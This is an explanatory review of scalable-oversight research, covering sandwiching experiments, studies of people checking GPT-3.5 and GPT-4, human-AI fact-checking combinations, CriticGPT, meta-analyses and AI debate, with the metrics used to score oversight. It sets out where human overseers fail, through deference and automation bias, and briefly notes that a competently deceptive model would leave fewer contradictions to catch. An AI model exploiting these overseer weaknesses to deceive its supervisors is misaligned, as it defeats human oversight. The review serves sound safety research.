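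The voting formula causes part of the overconfidence. It multiplies the probabilities that the four people gave to each option. If all four choose the same option with 80 per cent confidence, their combined confidence is above 99 per cent. That would make sense if they made their mistakes independently, but all four had talked to the same assistant.

### Departures from full sandwiching

Using dataset labels in place of experts weakens premise 2, that ground truth on a test set can rank two overseers. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.49 per cent of the full set contains an error, such as a wrong answer in the key, an unclear question or two correct options. They found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they checked. Bowman and colleagues had noticed formatting errors in MMLU and used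 a version in which the maintainers had fixed the most systematic ones.

Errors scattered at random would mostly obscure the difference between assisted and unaided people, and a few of the confident answers marked wrong on MMLU may have been right. But in law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. They suggest that the models may have memorised the published answers. If so, a participant who accepted a memorised wrong answer would have earned a point. Errors at this rate could hardly explain an 18-point gain, but they make the ten-point lead over the model harder to interpret.

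Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after every question, so that they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. This feedback weakens premise 3, that the ranking carries over to the questions that matter, because overseers of a more capable model would have to decide without an answer key when their method had become reliable. Participants did not seem to learn much from the feedback over time. Five of the eight improved between the first and second halves of the assisted round, and the average improvement was 0.7 per cent. But somebody who discovered in the first ten questions that the assistant was bad at arithmetic would have benefited in both halves. The QuALITY instructions also told people that the assistant would get less than three quarters of the questions right on its own, which is information nobody could give an overseer about questions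 no one can mark.

The type of question used is another reason to doubt premise 3. Multiple-choice questions like these are common on the web, so the model had already trained for the task to some extent. Bowman and colleagues expect oversight to matter most when people ask a model for help with tasks quite different from those it was trained on.

In Cotra's design the novices train a model, but in this experiment they could only talk to a fixed one. Bowman and colleagues argue that success under this restriction is nearly as good as in the full design, since a developer could later train the model on the answers people reached with its help. That is possible, but about a quarter of the individual answers were wrong, and the experiment did not test what a model would learn from them. If the intended use is training, this weakens premise 4, that doing better than the baseline is good enough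 for the intended use.

Removing the strongest participants makes the result harder to extend to other judges, which is another problem for premise 3. The person dropped from the MMLU group had scored 84 per cent unaided, and the person dropped from the QuALITY group 89 per cent, well above the best model. Bowman and colleagues could not completely rule out cheating, but thought one participant was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They dropped both because sandwiching needs novices who know less than the model, and acknowledged that doing so made it harder to see cases where the assistant was no help.

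Including both people would raise H to 62.6 per cent on MMLU and 56.7 per cent on QuALITY. If the assistant neither helped nor harmed them, the gain over unaided people would fall to 14.6 points on MMLU and 22.6 points on QuALITY. Assisted people would still score higher, but the published result applies only to people who were worse at the task than the model.

### What the authors claimed

Bowman and colleagues presented the experiment as a proof of concept. They claimed that two existing datasets were suitable for sandwiching and that plain conversation with a model could substantially improve people's answers. They chose conversation as an obvious starting point and did not expect it to be the best method. They wrote that the results were "simply not strong enough" to validate the method for high-stakes use. They still aimed to find a method that works the first time, without expert feedback,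 which an experiment cannot demonstrate if participants see the answer after every question.

In slides from 2023, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described the goal as using language models to answer factual questions "no human could otherwise answer". By then his main approach was debate between AIs before a human judge, and he wanted harder questions to test it on. MMLU has since become too easy for sandwiching experiments, which need a model that performs worse than experts. LLM Stats, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists GPT-5 at 92.5 per cent, above the estimated expert score.

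People working with the assistant did better than the assistant alone, but this may not mean that they had learned to supervise it. Bowman and colleagues took the improvement as preliminary evidence that the model had knowledge it was failing to use without help, but the participants' own knowledge could have produced the same improvement. The ten-point lead over the model rules out the possibility that participants simply deferred on every question. They may still have answered the questions they knew and deferred on the rest, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias* may explain part of the gain on MMLU.

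## The 2025 Modulo Research studies: better than unaided, no better than the model

In two experiments, Gabriel Recchia of Modulo Research and six co-authors tested people who knew much less about the questions than Anthropic's participants did in 2022. They asked about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that very few people know, and provided a model that answered three quarters of the questions correctly. Participants who chatted with the model improved on their first guesses by 16 percentage points but still scored lower than the model alone. Others spent about 20 minutes per question checking the model's answers on the web, and they also did no better than the model.

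### Questioning a chat assistant

The 192 participants in the chat study came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Recchia and colleagues had tested it on all the questions beforehand, so they could give each participant three it had answered correctly and one it had got wrong.

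Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then questioned GPT-3.5, typically for about seven minutes per question, and revised their probabilities. The instructions warned that the assistant was usually but not always right, and recommended the questioning techniques that had seemed to work in 2022. Participants could not search the web.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55 per cent to 71 per cent, while GPT-3.5 alone had scored 75. This passes the comparative standard, since T − H is +16 points. The comparison is also cleaner than Anthropic's, because the same people answered the same questions before and after getting help. But T − max(H, M) is −4 points, and that shortfall is statistically significant too. A participant who copied GPT-3.5's original answers would have been more accurate than the average participant, and would have taken a few seconds instead of seven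 minutes.

### Accuracy where the model was wrong

Human judgement can raise accuracy only on the questions that the model gets wrong, because accepting a right answer leaves it right. Approving a wrong answer also causes harm. In training it rewards the model for the mistake, and in use it leaves the mistake uncorrected.

Let c be the share of the model's errors on which the assisted judge gives the right answer, and let f be the share of the model's right answers that the judge turns into wrong ones. The accuracy of the assisted judge is then

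T = M(1 − f) + (1 − M)c

and T is higher than M only if (1 − M)c is greater than Mf. When the model is right three quarters of the time, c has to be more than three times f.

In the chat study, the questions given to each of the 192 participants included one that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases, so c, the rate at which they corrected the model's errors, was 37.5 per cent. Tossing a coin would have produced about 96 right answers. The overall score implies that f, the rate at which they spoiled the model's right answers, was about 18 per cent. Because c was only about twice f, participants scored lower than the model.

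Even 37.5 per cent overstates how well participants checked the model. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found 20 in which GPT-3.5 had supported the correct answer, despite having got the question wrong earlier, so a participant could get those right by deferring to it. Another 12 involved slips, rule-breaking, prior knowledge or no useful information. In the remaining 40, or 21 per cent of the cases in which there was an error to catch, participants had caught the model in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. Contradictions may also become harder to find, since a model that deceived people competently, or held consistent false beliefs, would produce few of them.

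Before the conversation, half the participants read two arguments written by GPT-3.5, one for each possible answer. The idea came from psychological research in which considering the opposite view made people less biased. The final answers of these participants were 73 per cent accurate, compared with 69 per cent for those who saw no arguments, but their improvement from first guess to final answer was not significantly larger. They were significantly more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong, with no matching loss on the others. If the whole four-point difference came from that quarter of the questions, their accuracy there was about 16 points higher.

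This is the most encouraging result in the chat study, but it barely shows in the overall score. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same improvement would add less than one point to that score. Recchia and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, however, so the result needs to be replicated.

A later experiment with similar help gave a less hopeful result. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where the model was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's own 37.7, but mostly because people adopted correct suggestions. Accuracy did not improve significantly where the model was wrong. The results may differ because the questions in the chat study had only two options, so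 one of the two arguments always supported the right answer. On a question with more possible answers, the model's two most likely answers can both be wrong.

Half the participants in the chat study knew that they could earn £6 if GPT-3.5 became at least ten points more accurate by imitating their way of questioning it, but they did no better than the rest. Nobody's method reached that target, although one came within a tenth of a point. That participant had held very long conversations, which probably helped by giving the model more steps in which to reconsider, as asking a model to reason step by step does.

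### Twenty minutes of web research

Recchia and colleagues made the next test more generous, because seven minutes with an unreliable chatbot and no other source is hard. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to work through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. Experts checked the answers and helped reword existing law and surgery questions so that a web search would not turn up the originals. GPT-4 had answered 36 of the 48 correctly.

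For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and gave a final probability. This setup is a form of open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for. About half the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, each with a priority.

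One item was to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The translations differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*, and GPT-4 chose *klaku* on the grounds that *krixa* means to scream. Its high-priority suggestions were to look up the two words, and a lower-priority one was to check whether a Lojban idiom or nuance affected the translation.

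Participants with this guidance averaged 73 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the first 67 people, the guidance seemed to do slight harm. That disadvantage disappeared among the other 39, who had somewhat different instructions and earned a $15 bonus for every correct answer.

The guidance was poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that only 39 per cent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction, and only 55 per cent of those it had labelled high priority. People who received the suggestions moved less towards GPT-4's answer than people who didn't when it was right, but just as far when it was wrong. This experiment can't rule out that better guidance would have helped.

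Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the same questions on the web without seeing any AI output, and they averaged 73 per cent. People who saw GPT-4's answer and then did research improved a great deal on their own first guesses, and the odds they gave to the correct answer roughly tripled. But they did at most about a point better than the people who had the web and no AI. The 16-point gain in the chat study is also measured against first guesses, so it may partly come from spending seven more minutes on a question. A comparison with unaided judgement is fair only if the unaided people have the same time and the same other tools.

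Ten people are too few to settle the matter, especially as they were not randomly assigned to that group. Their scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with four among the people who saw GPT-4's answers without guidance. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50 and 58. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have moved researchers' scores towards the model's own 75 per cent, raising the lowest and reducing the highest.

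### Growing surer of a wrong answer

Participants' research increased their average confidence in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them tell the two apart, but it should have lowered their confidence in the wrong ones.

Suppose a researcher starts out 75 per cent sure of an answer. Her searches would turn up contrary evidence for 30 per cent of wrong answers and, misleadingly, for 5 per cent of right ones. If she finds nothing against the answer, her confidence should rise only slightly, to 80 per cent. If she finds contrary evidence, it should drop to 33 per cent. Her average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75 to 66 per cent. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding no contradiction,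 or to confirming some detail of GPT-4's reasoning.

Participants' accounts support this. Recchia and colleagues quote one who judged a piece of evidence admissible because it met several exceptions to the hearsay rule, and who saw no reason to favour the other answer. Another could not follow the law involved and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Recchia and his co-authors attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports what one already believes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias, a more specific tendency, as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The two can work together, since a person may believe an answer because a machine produced it and then interpret everything else as support for it. Laziness or the effort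 required can add to the problem. The same report describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, so these figures may overstate the effect in a clinic.

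*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found much less automation bias, at about 7 per cent. The pathologists were reluctant to accept any suggestion, correct or not, that contradicted their first assessment. This may be the same attachment to a first belief that the freelancers showed, but the pathologists had formed that belief themselves, whereas the freelancers had little basis for an opinion on Lojban or surgery before they saw GPT-4's.

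*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) replicated the chat study's central result with 46 physicians working in dermatology. The physicians answered exam questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The published counts imply that the system alone was right in 87.5 per cent of these decisions, so T − H was about +12 points and T − max(H, M) about −5. In the 92 decisions where the system was wrong, the physicians' correct answers fell from 48 to 31 after they saw its answer.

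The citations, which were meant to make the answers checkable, contributed to this. Physicians who had been right and then saw a wrong answer kept their own 92 per cent of the time when they thought that none of the sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought that a source did. The numbers are small, and the physicians may have found sources convincing partly because they were already unsure. Still, the help raised average accuracy while making these physicians worse at catching the system's errors.

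### Another look at the 2022 transcripts

Anthropic's participants had beaten both their own unaided scores and the model, so Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts to find out how. On MMLU, the exam questions, longer conversations went with worse answers, the opposite of what they might have expected if close questioning had produced the gain. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and each additional message was associated with 7 per cent lower odds of a correct answer. Accuracy was highest when participants asked the assistant nothing. The pattern was stronger in data from a replication that Anthropic had run with a more capable model.

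These results fit the idea that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. Unaided people scored 57 per cent on four-option questions, so they knew about 43 per cent of the answers if they guessed at random on the others. With a plain prompt, the assistant also scored 57 per cent. If it was equally accurate on the questions people didn't know, someone who accepted its answers only on those questions would score about 76 per cent. This rough estimate is close to the 75 per cent that participants scored.

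So the strategy could account for the entire MMLU gain, though this does not show that it did. The assistant was probably less accurate than average on the questions that people found hard, which would lower the estimate. The link between long conversations and wrong answers could also arise because hard questions make people ask more and fail more often. Close questioning could have helped on every hard question and still produced the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gain.

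The re-analysis doesn't change the finding that people with the assistant answered more questions correctly, and a developer who needed good answers that year would have been right to use the method. But it makes that finding weaker evidence that people can supervise a model. T − max(H, M) can be positive because a person and a model know different things, even if neither can judge what the other contributes. That advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know. It was absent in the chat study, where participants knew very little about the subjects.

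On QuALITY, which asks questions about long stories, Recchia and colleagues found no relation between the length of a conversation and its success. Participants averaged 4.5 messages whether they were right or wrong. They had no time to read the story, and few could have answered from knowledge, but they could check the assistant's quotations against the text. Their ten-point lead over the model on QuALITY is therefore better evidence of supervision than the equally large lead on MMLU. The freelancers who checked GPT-4 also had an independent source, the whole web, but did not benefit in the same way. Participants could verify a quotation by finding it in the story, but a legal argument can rest on accurate statements of law and still reach the wrong conclusion.

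### The gain from checking nothing

If people are right 55 per cent of the time unaided and a model is right 95 per cent of the time, people who accept all the model's answers will also score 95 per cent. T − H will be 40 points, even though they will have caught none of the model's errors. If the model were right 75 per cent of the time, T − H would be 20 points. T − H therefore grows with the model's accuracy even when nobody checks the answers. A developer who tracked only T − H over several generations of models could mistakenly report this growth as steady progress in oversight.

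The stricter measure, T − max(H, M), is zero for these people, but it can rank them above people who supervise well. Suppose another group checks the same model's answers to 1,000 two-choice questions. They correct 30 of its 50 errors but reject 38 of its 950 right answers.

| | Accept every answer | Check the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 950 of 950 | 912 of 950 |
| Errors corrected | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
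| Accuracy (T) | 95.0% | 94.2% |
| Gain over the unaided judge, T − H | +40.0 points | +39.2 points |
| Gain over the better part, T − max(H, M) | 0 points | −0.8 points |

The people who check the model's answers correct most of its errors but score worse on both measures. With a model this accurate, c must be more than 19 times f before checking raises accuracy, and with one that is right 99 per cent of the time, it must be more than 99 times f. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but an overseer usually has reason to weigh them differently. In this example, the people who check do less harm overall if a missed error is at least about 27 per cent more harmful than a wrongly rejected answer. For a drug dose or a safety certificate, it could easily be a hundred times more harmful.

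Experiments should therefore report c and f separately. Reporting c alone is not enough, because on two-choice questions anyone who always contradicted the model would correct all of its errors. Measuring c also becomes harder as models improve, because a model that is right 95 per cent of the time makes only about five errors in 100 questions. The people checking its answers will also see few errors. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee an AI system as it becomes more reliable.

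Researchers can get more errors by using consultancy, in which the AI has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always defers to the AI then scores only 50 per cent, so deference no longer looks like success. But the judges have no good reason to trust such an AI, whereas people who oversee a real system usually know that it is right most of the time. Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy to preserve that trust, and they recommend it as a baseline for other methods. They knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. They also caution that their results cover two simple forms of help and are little evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general.

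## Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had an AI check facts on its own when it was confident, and people judged only the sentences it was unsure about. In the Modulo chat study, by contrast, people gave the final verdict on every question. The Google DeepMind team wanted the human and the AI together to be more accurate than either alone, which is a stricter goal than improving on unaided people. On 1,918 sentences, people scored 80.6 per cent, the AI 87.7 and the combination 89.3.

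### The sentences, the raters and the AI

The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers made up a typical example, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about why some lakes are green. Three people with special training in fact-checking rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers took the majority rating as the ground truth. They dropped any sentence that at least one of the three thought contained nothing to check.

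The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, selecting them for general competence rather than fact-checking skill. Participants could search the web. In the first round, 475 of them gave an average of 5.5 usable ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1 per cent of the time. A majority vote was right 80.6 per cent of the time, though an appendix gives 84.7 per cent for the same round. Both figures are below the AI's.

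The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict of the rest, which numbered 33 on average. Its confidence was the share of those runs that agreed with the majority, which is never below a half because there were only two possible verdicts.

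### Dividing the sentences by confidence

The procedure for combining the ratings has three steps.

1. Run the AI rater and calculate its confidence.
2. If the confidence is above a threshold, accept the AI's verdict.
3. If it is at or below the threshold, ignore that verdict and use the majority vote of people who judged the sentence.

The researchers set the threshold at 0.62, which sent 280 sentences, or 15 per cent, to people. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and people 71.3. The gain over the AI alone depends only on the sentences that change hands. If q is their share of the total, and h and m are the accuracies of people and the AI on them, then

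T − M = q(h − m)

where T is now the accuracy of the whole procedure. Here the gain is 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 points, which amounts to about 30 more correct verdicts. It is small but statistically significant. Deference can't explain it, because nobody in this first round saw the AI's output.

Having people review only the uncertain sentences also makes it much easier for them to improve on the AI's accuracy. Over the full set, a reviewer would raise accuracy only if the share of the AI's errors they corrected was more than seven times the share of its right answers they changed to wrong ones. Among the 280 uncertain sentences, one and a half times that share is enough.

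But the AI also made mistakes when it was confident. Its overall score implies about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the uncertain sentences. The other 125 or so were above the confidence threshold, where the AI's verdict stood regardless of the human ratings. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, the combination would have scored only 93.5 per cent.

### Search results, evidence and verdicts

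Next, the researchers tested whether the AI could help people judge the sentences it was unsure about, even though it was worse than people at judging those sentences. They ran ten experiments with different participants, about 70 in each. One group worked unassisted. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, which could include its search results, the quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The ninth assisted group saw something like a one-round debate, with one full output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not.

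The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters in five of the groups on the 280 sentences. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (implied) |
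| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | – | – |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right, but worse than a coin toss when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance, meaning that people are less accurate on the AI's errors with its help than without it. Over-reliance persisted when raters also saw the AI's confidence score. It also occurred when they saw the verdict and confidence score without the reasoning, although they were told that the verdict might be wrong. In a separate test, a bonus equal to an hour's pay for scoring at least 80 per cent did not reduce over-reliance.

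Showing people the evidence alone was the only kind of help that improved their accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. One plausible reason is that the AI could find a useful passage and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, while people who saw only the passage could draw their own. Participants in the 2022 reading task used the assistant in a similar way, asking it for quotations and looking them up in the story.

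The debate-like condition didn't cause over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI was right, and it had the lowest overall score. Raters may have ignored it. Its two outputs together were about twice as long as any other form of help, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides.

Every kind of help made people slower, so some of the six-point gain from evidence could come from spending longer on each sentence. However, people who saw only search results took the longest and barely improved. Chance is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gain. It would produce a difference this clear about 2 per cent of the time in a single comparison, but with nine comparisons the probability of at least one such result is closer to one in five.

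### What practice did to the gain

The researchers repeated that condition to combine evidence with majority voting, and let people from the earlier rounds take part again. The majority vote was right on 84.5 per cent of the uncertain sentences, which raised the whole procedure's accuracy from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent. This is the highest figure in the paper, but the comparison is between assisted people, many of whom had practice, and unassisted people from the first round.

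In a later round, the researchers made the comparison fairer by running four conditions at the same time and combining each with the AI at the same threshold. The same pool of raters had more practice by then, and unassisted individuals scored 82.7 per cent on the full set, up from 75.1.

| Help for people on the uncertain sentences | Accuracy of the combination |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
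| Full output without confidence | 89.3% |
| Full output with confidence | 88.9% |

The benefit of evidence had shrunk from 2.0 points to 0.2. Showing people everything, including the confidence score, significantly lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences. Jain and colleagues conclude that the value of a kind of help depends on the skill of the people who receive it. They also say that practice may explain part of the 91.3 per cent. Dividing the work by confidence still improved accuracy. Even when people had no assistance, the combination was 2.6 points more accurate than the AI alone.

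### Earlier attempts to beat both parts

Two results from 2024 had already made this goal look difficult. In the first, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to record what they had done, so the researchers knew where those bugs were without needing an expert to spot them. Because inserted bugs may differ from the mistakes a model makes naturally, the researchers also used code in which earlier raters had noticed real errors.

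The unaided reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On the naturally occurring errors, reviewers who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. CriticGPT often complained about trivial points or bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who used its critiques removed some of these false alarms, but still raised more than people working alone. So T − max(H, M) was roughly zero for thoroughness, but a measure that counts only the bugs caught leaves out the human reviewers' contribution in reducing false alarms, which can waste engineers' time.

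The other result came from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expresses each difference in standard deviations to compare experiments with different scoring systems. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone.

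The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One research group in the review used the same design and an equally accurate AI for two of its tasks.

| Task | H | M | T | T − H | T − max(H, M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
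| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The hotel task, like the invented kitchen assistant, has the larger gain over unaided people but a loss against the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement, while people who are bad at it can't tell which advice to reject. In over 95 per cent of the systems they reviewed, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so poor judgement about when to overrule it would lower the score.

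Dividing the work by confidence avoids this problem, because Jain and colleagues counted people's votes only on the group of sentences where people did better than the AI.

An updated meta-analysis found a similar pattern with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found the studies and extracted the data from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and the human checks on the agents' work were small. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation.

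### The human share as AI improves

The gain from human raters, q(h − m), could disappear in two ways. A better AI rater might be unsure less often, which would shrink q, or it might become as good as people on the sentences it is unsure about. If the AI had scored 71.3 per cent on the 280 sentences instead of 60.5, sending them to the people in the first round would have gained nothing.

Two follow-ups from 2026 used more recent models. Xu and colleagues combined people's answers with those of GPT-5-mini on questions that tested knowledge, reading, reasoning and the detection of deception. The model alone scored 68.9 per cent, and people scored 49.9 per cent by majority vote. The best combination scored 69.3 per cent and left at least 93 per cent of the questions to the AI. Its 0.4-point gain over the AI alone was too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on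 only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have added at most 8.9 points to the AI's score.

In the second follow-up, people did almost as well as the AI, so it is a useful check on whether the people in the previous experiment were just too weak. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gathered 3,957 items, including conversations in which an AI might be lying and plans that might be unsafe. The majority vote of three people scored 62.5 per cent and Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78.0. That figure is generous because it also counts people's lucky guesses, but there was still plenty to gain. People's mistakes also overlapped less with a model's than Sonnet's and Gemini's did with each other, which is a reason to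 prefer a human second opinion to one from another AI.

Nearly all of that potential went unused. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they chose the best rule for each after seeing the results, the combined answers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI.

Help from the AI tended to make people's mistakes more like its own. People who saw three possible answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6 per cent of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7 per cent for unassisted people, although overall accuracy was almost the same. On detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy was 81.2 per cent, compared with 89.7 per cent for unassisted people. These comparisons were not randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

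Rishub Jain, a lead author of the Google DeepMind experiments, led both follow-ups. He now works at Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former Google DeepMind staff founded with an initial grant of $11 million to pursue this line of work. Both teams had to look for tasks that were hard enough for the models. Xu and colleagues excluded one set of factual questions from the combination tests because GPT-5-mini got 98.3 per cent of them right, and Shi and colleagues rejected several benchmarks because models were already close to perfect on them. The results therefore describe tasks on which people still have something to add, and probably overstate how common such tasks are.

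### Choosing the threshold

A developer can't tell from the AI's confidence alone when to hand a question to people. At 62 per cent agreement between runs, for example, the AI might be more or less accurate than people. To set the threshold, the developer has to score both against an answer key, try different thresholds and keep the one that gives the most accurate combination. The finished procedure can then run without the answer key.

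Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 using the same 1,918 sentences on which they reported the result. They acknowledge this as a key limitation, because a threshold that fits one set of sentences unusually well may do worse on the next. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI, which makes it less likely that the whole gain came from a lucky choice. But the later rounds reused the same sentences, so they don't test the threshold on new ones. Both follow-ups set their thresholds on one group of questions and measured accuracy on another, which may partly explain why their gains were smaller, though their tasks and models were also different.

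The method also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. On the three deception datasets in the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On two of those datasets, people's mistakes overlapped relatively little with the model's, so people could have helped the most there, but the model's confidence did not indicate when to ask them.

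For questions that no expert can answer, a developer would have to use a threshold set on questions that experts can answer. That relies on premise 3 and also assumes that the AI's confidence means the same thing on harder material. Jain and colleagues expect answer keys to become harder to obtain as AI improves. Once an AI rater is better than the fact-checkers who wrote the key, some of its correct verdicts will count as errors. The threshold that scores best against that key could then send sentences to people even though the AI had judged them correctly.

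## Debates judged by people

In a debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and each tries to expose the mistakes in the other's case. Researchers hope that the judge will recognise mistakes an opponent points out, even those the judge could never have found alone. Experiments have found anything from no benefit to a large one, partly because researchers have compared debate with very different alternatives. In October 2026, one team reported that debate corrected many people's mistaken answers, and another reported that a debater's style could persuade people to accept a false answer.

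### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. Two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train both agents to win, and could then use an agent's opening answer without holding a debate.

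Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first statement and then of Alaska after Alice's objection, so the debate continues until one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The agents follow a single line of objection and reply rather than listing everything relevant about the two places, which is how a short debate could settle a question that involves a vast number of considerations.

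The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which the debaters can see a photograph but the judge cannot. Alice says one spot is a cat's green eye. Bob, who has to pretend the animal is a dog, says it is a blade of grass. If it were grass, there should be more green just above or below it, so Bob needs another lie. Each debater can reveal one pixel, and Alice reveals hers when Bob runs out of explanations. The team played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult against people who knew how to play.

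A mathematical example shows how debate could help a judge check an answer they couldn't work out alone. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. The judge can't count them, but can add and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice must also state the count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob chooses again, and after about 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice's total is false and Bob always chooses correctly, she loses the debate.

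Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of computational complexity. Let J be a quick check that the judge can carry out. A judge alone can answer any question q that J settles directly. With one agent, the judge can also settle questions where some proof x passes the check, written ∃x J(q, x). With two agents, Alice needs a claim x that survives every reply y from Bob, written ∃x ∀y J(q, x, y). Further rounds add further alternations of ∃ and ∀. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. It assumes that the judge applies J correctly and that the agents play perfectly, which requires, among other things, that Bob can find the flaw in a false argument.

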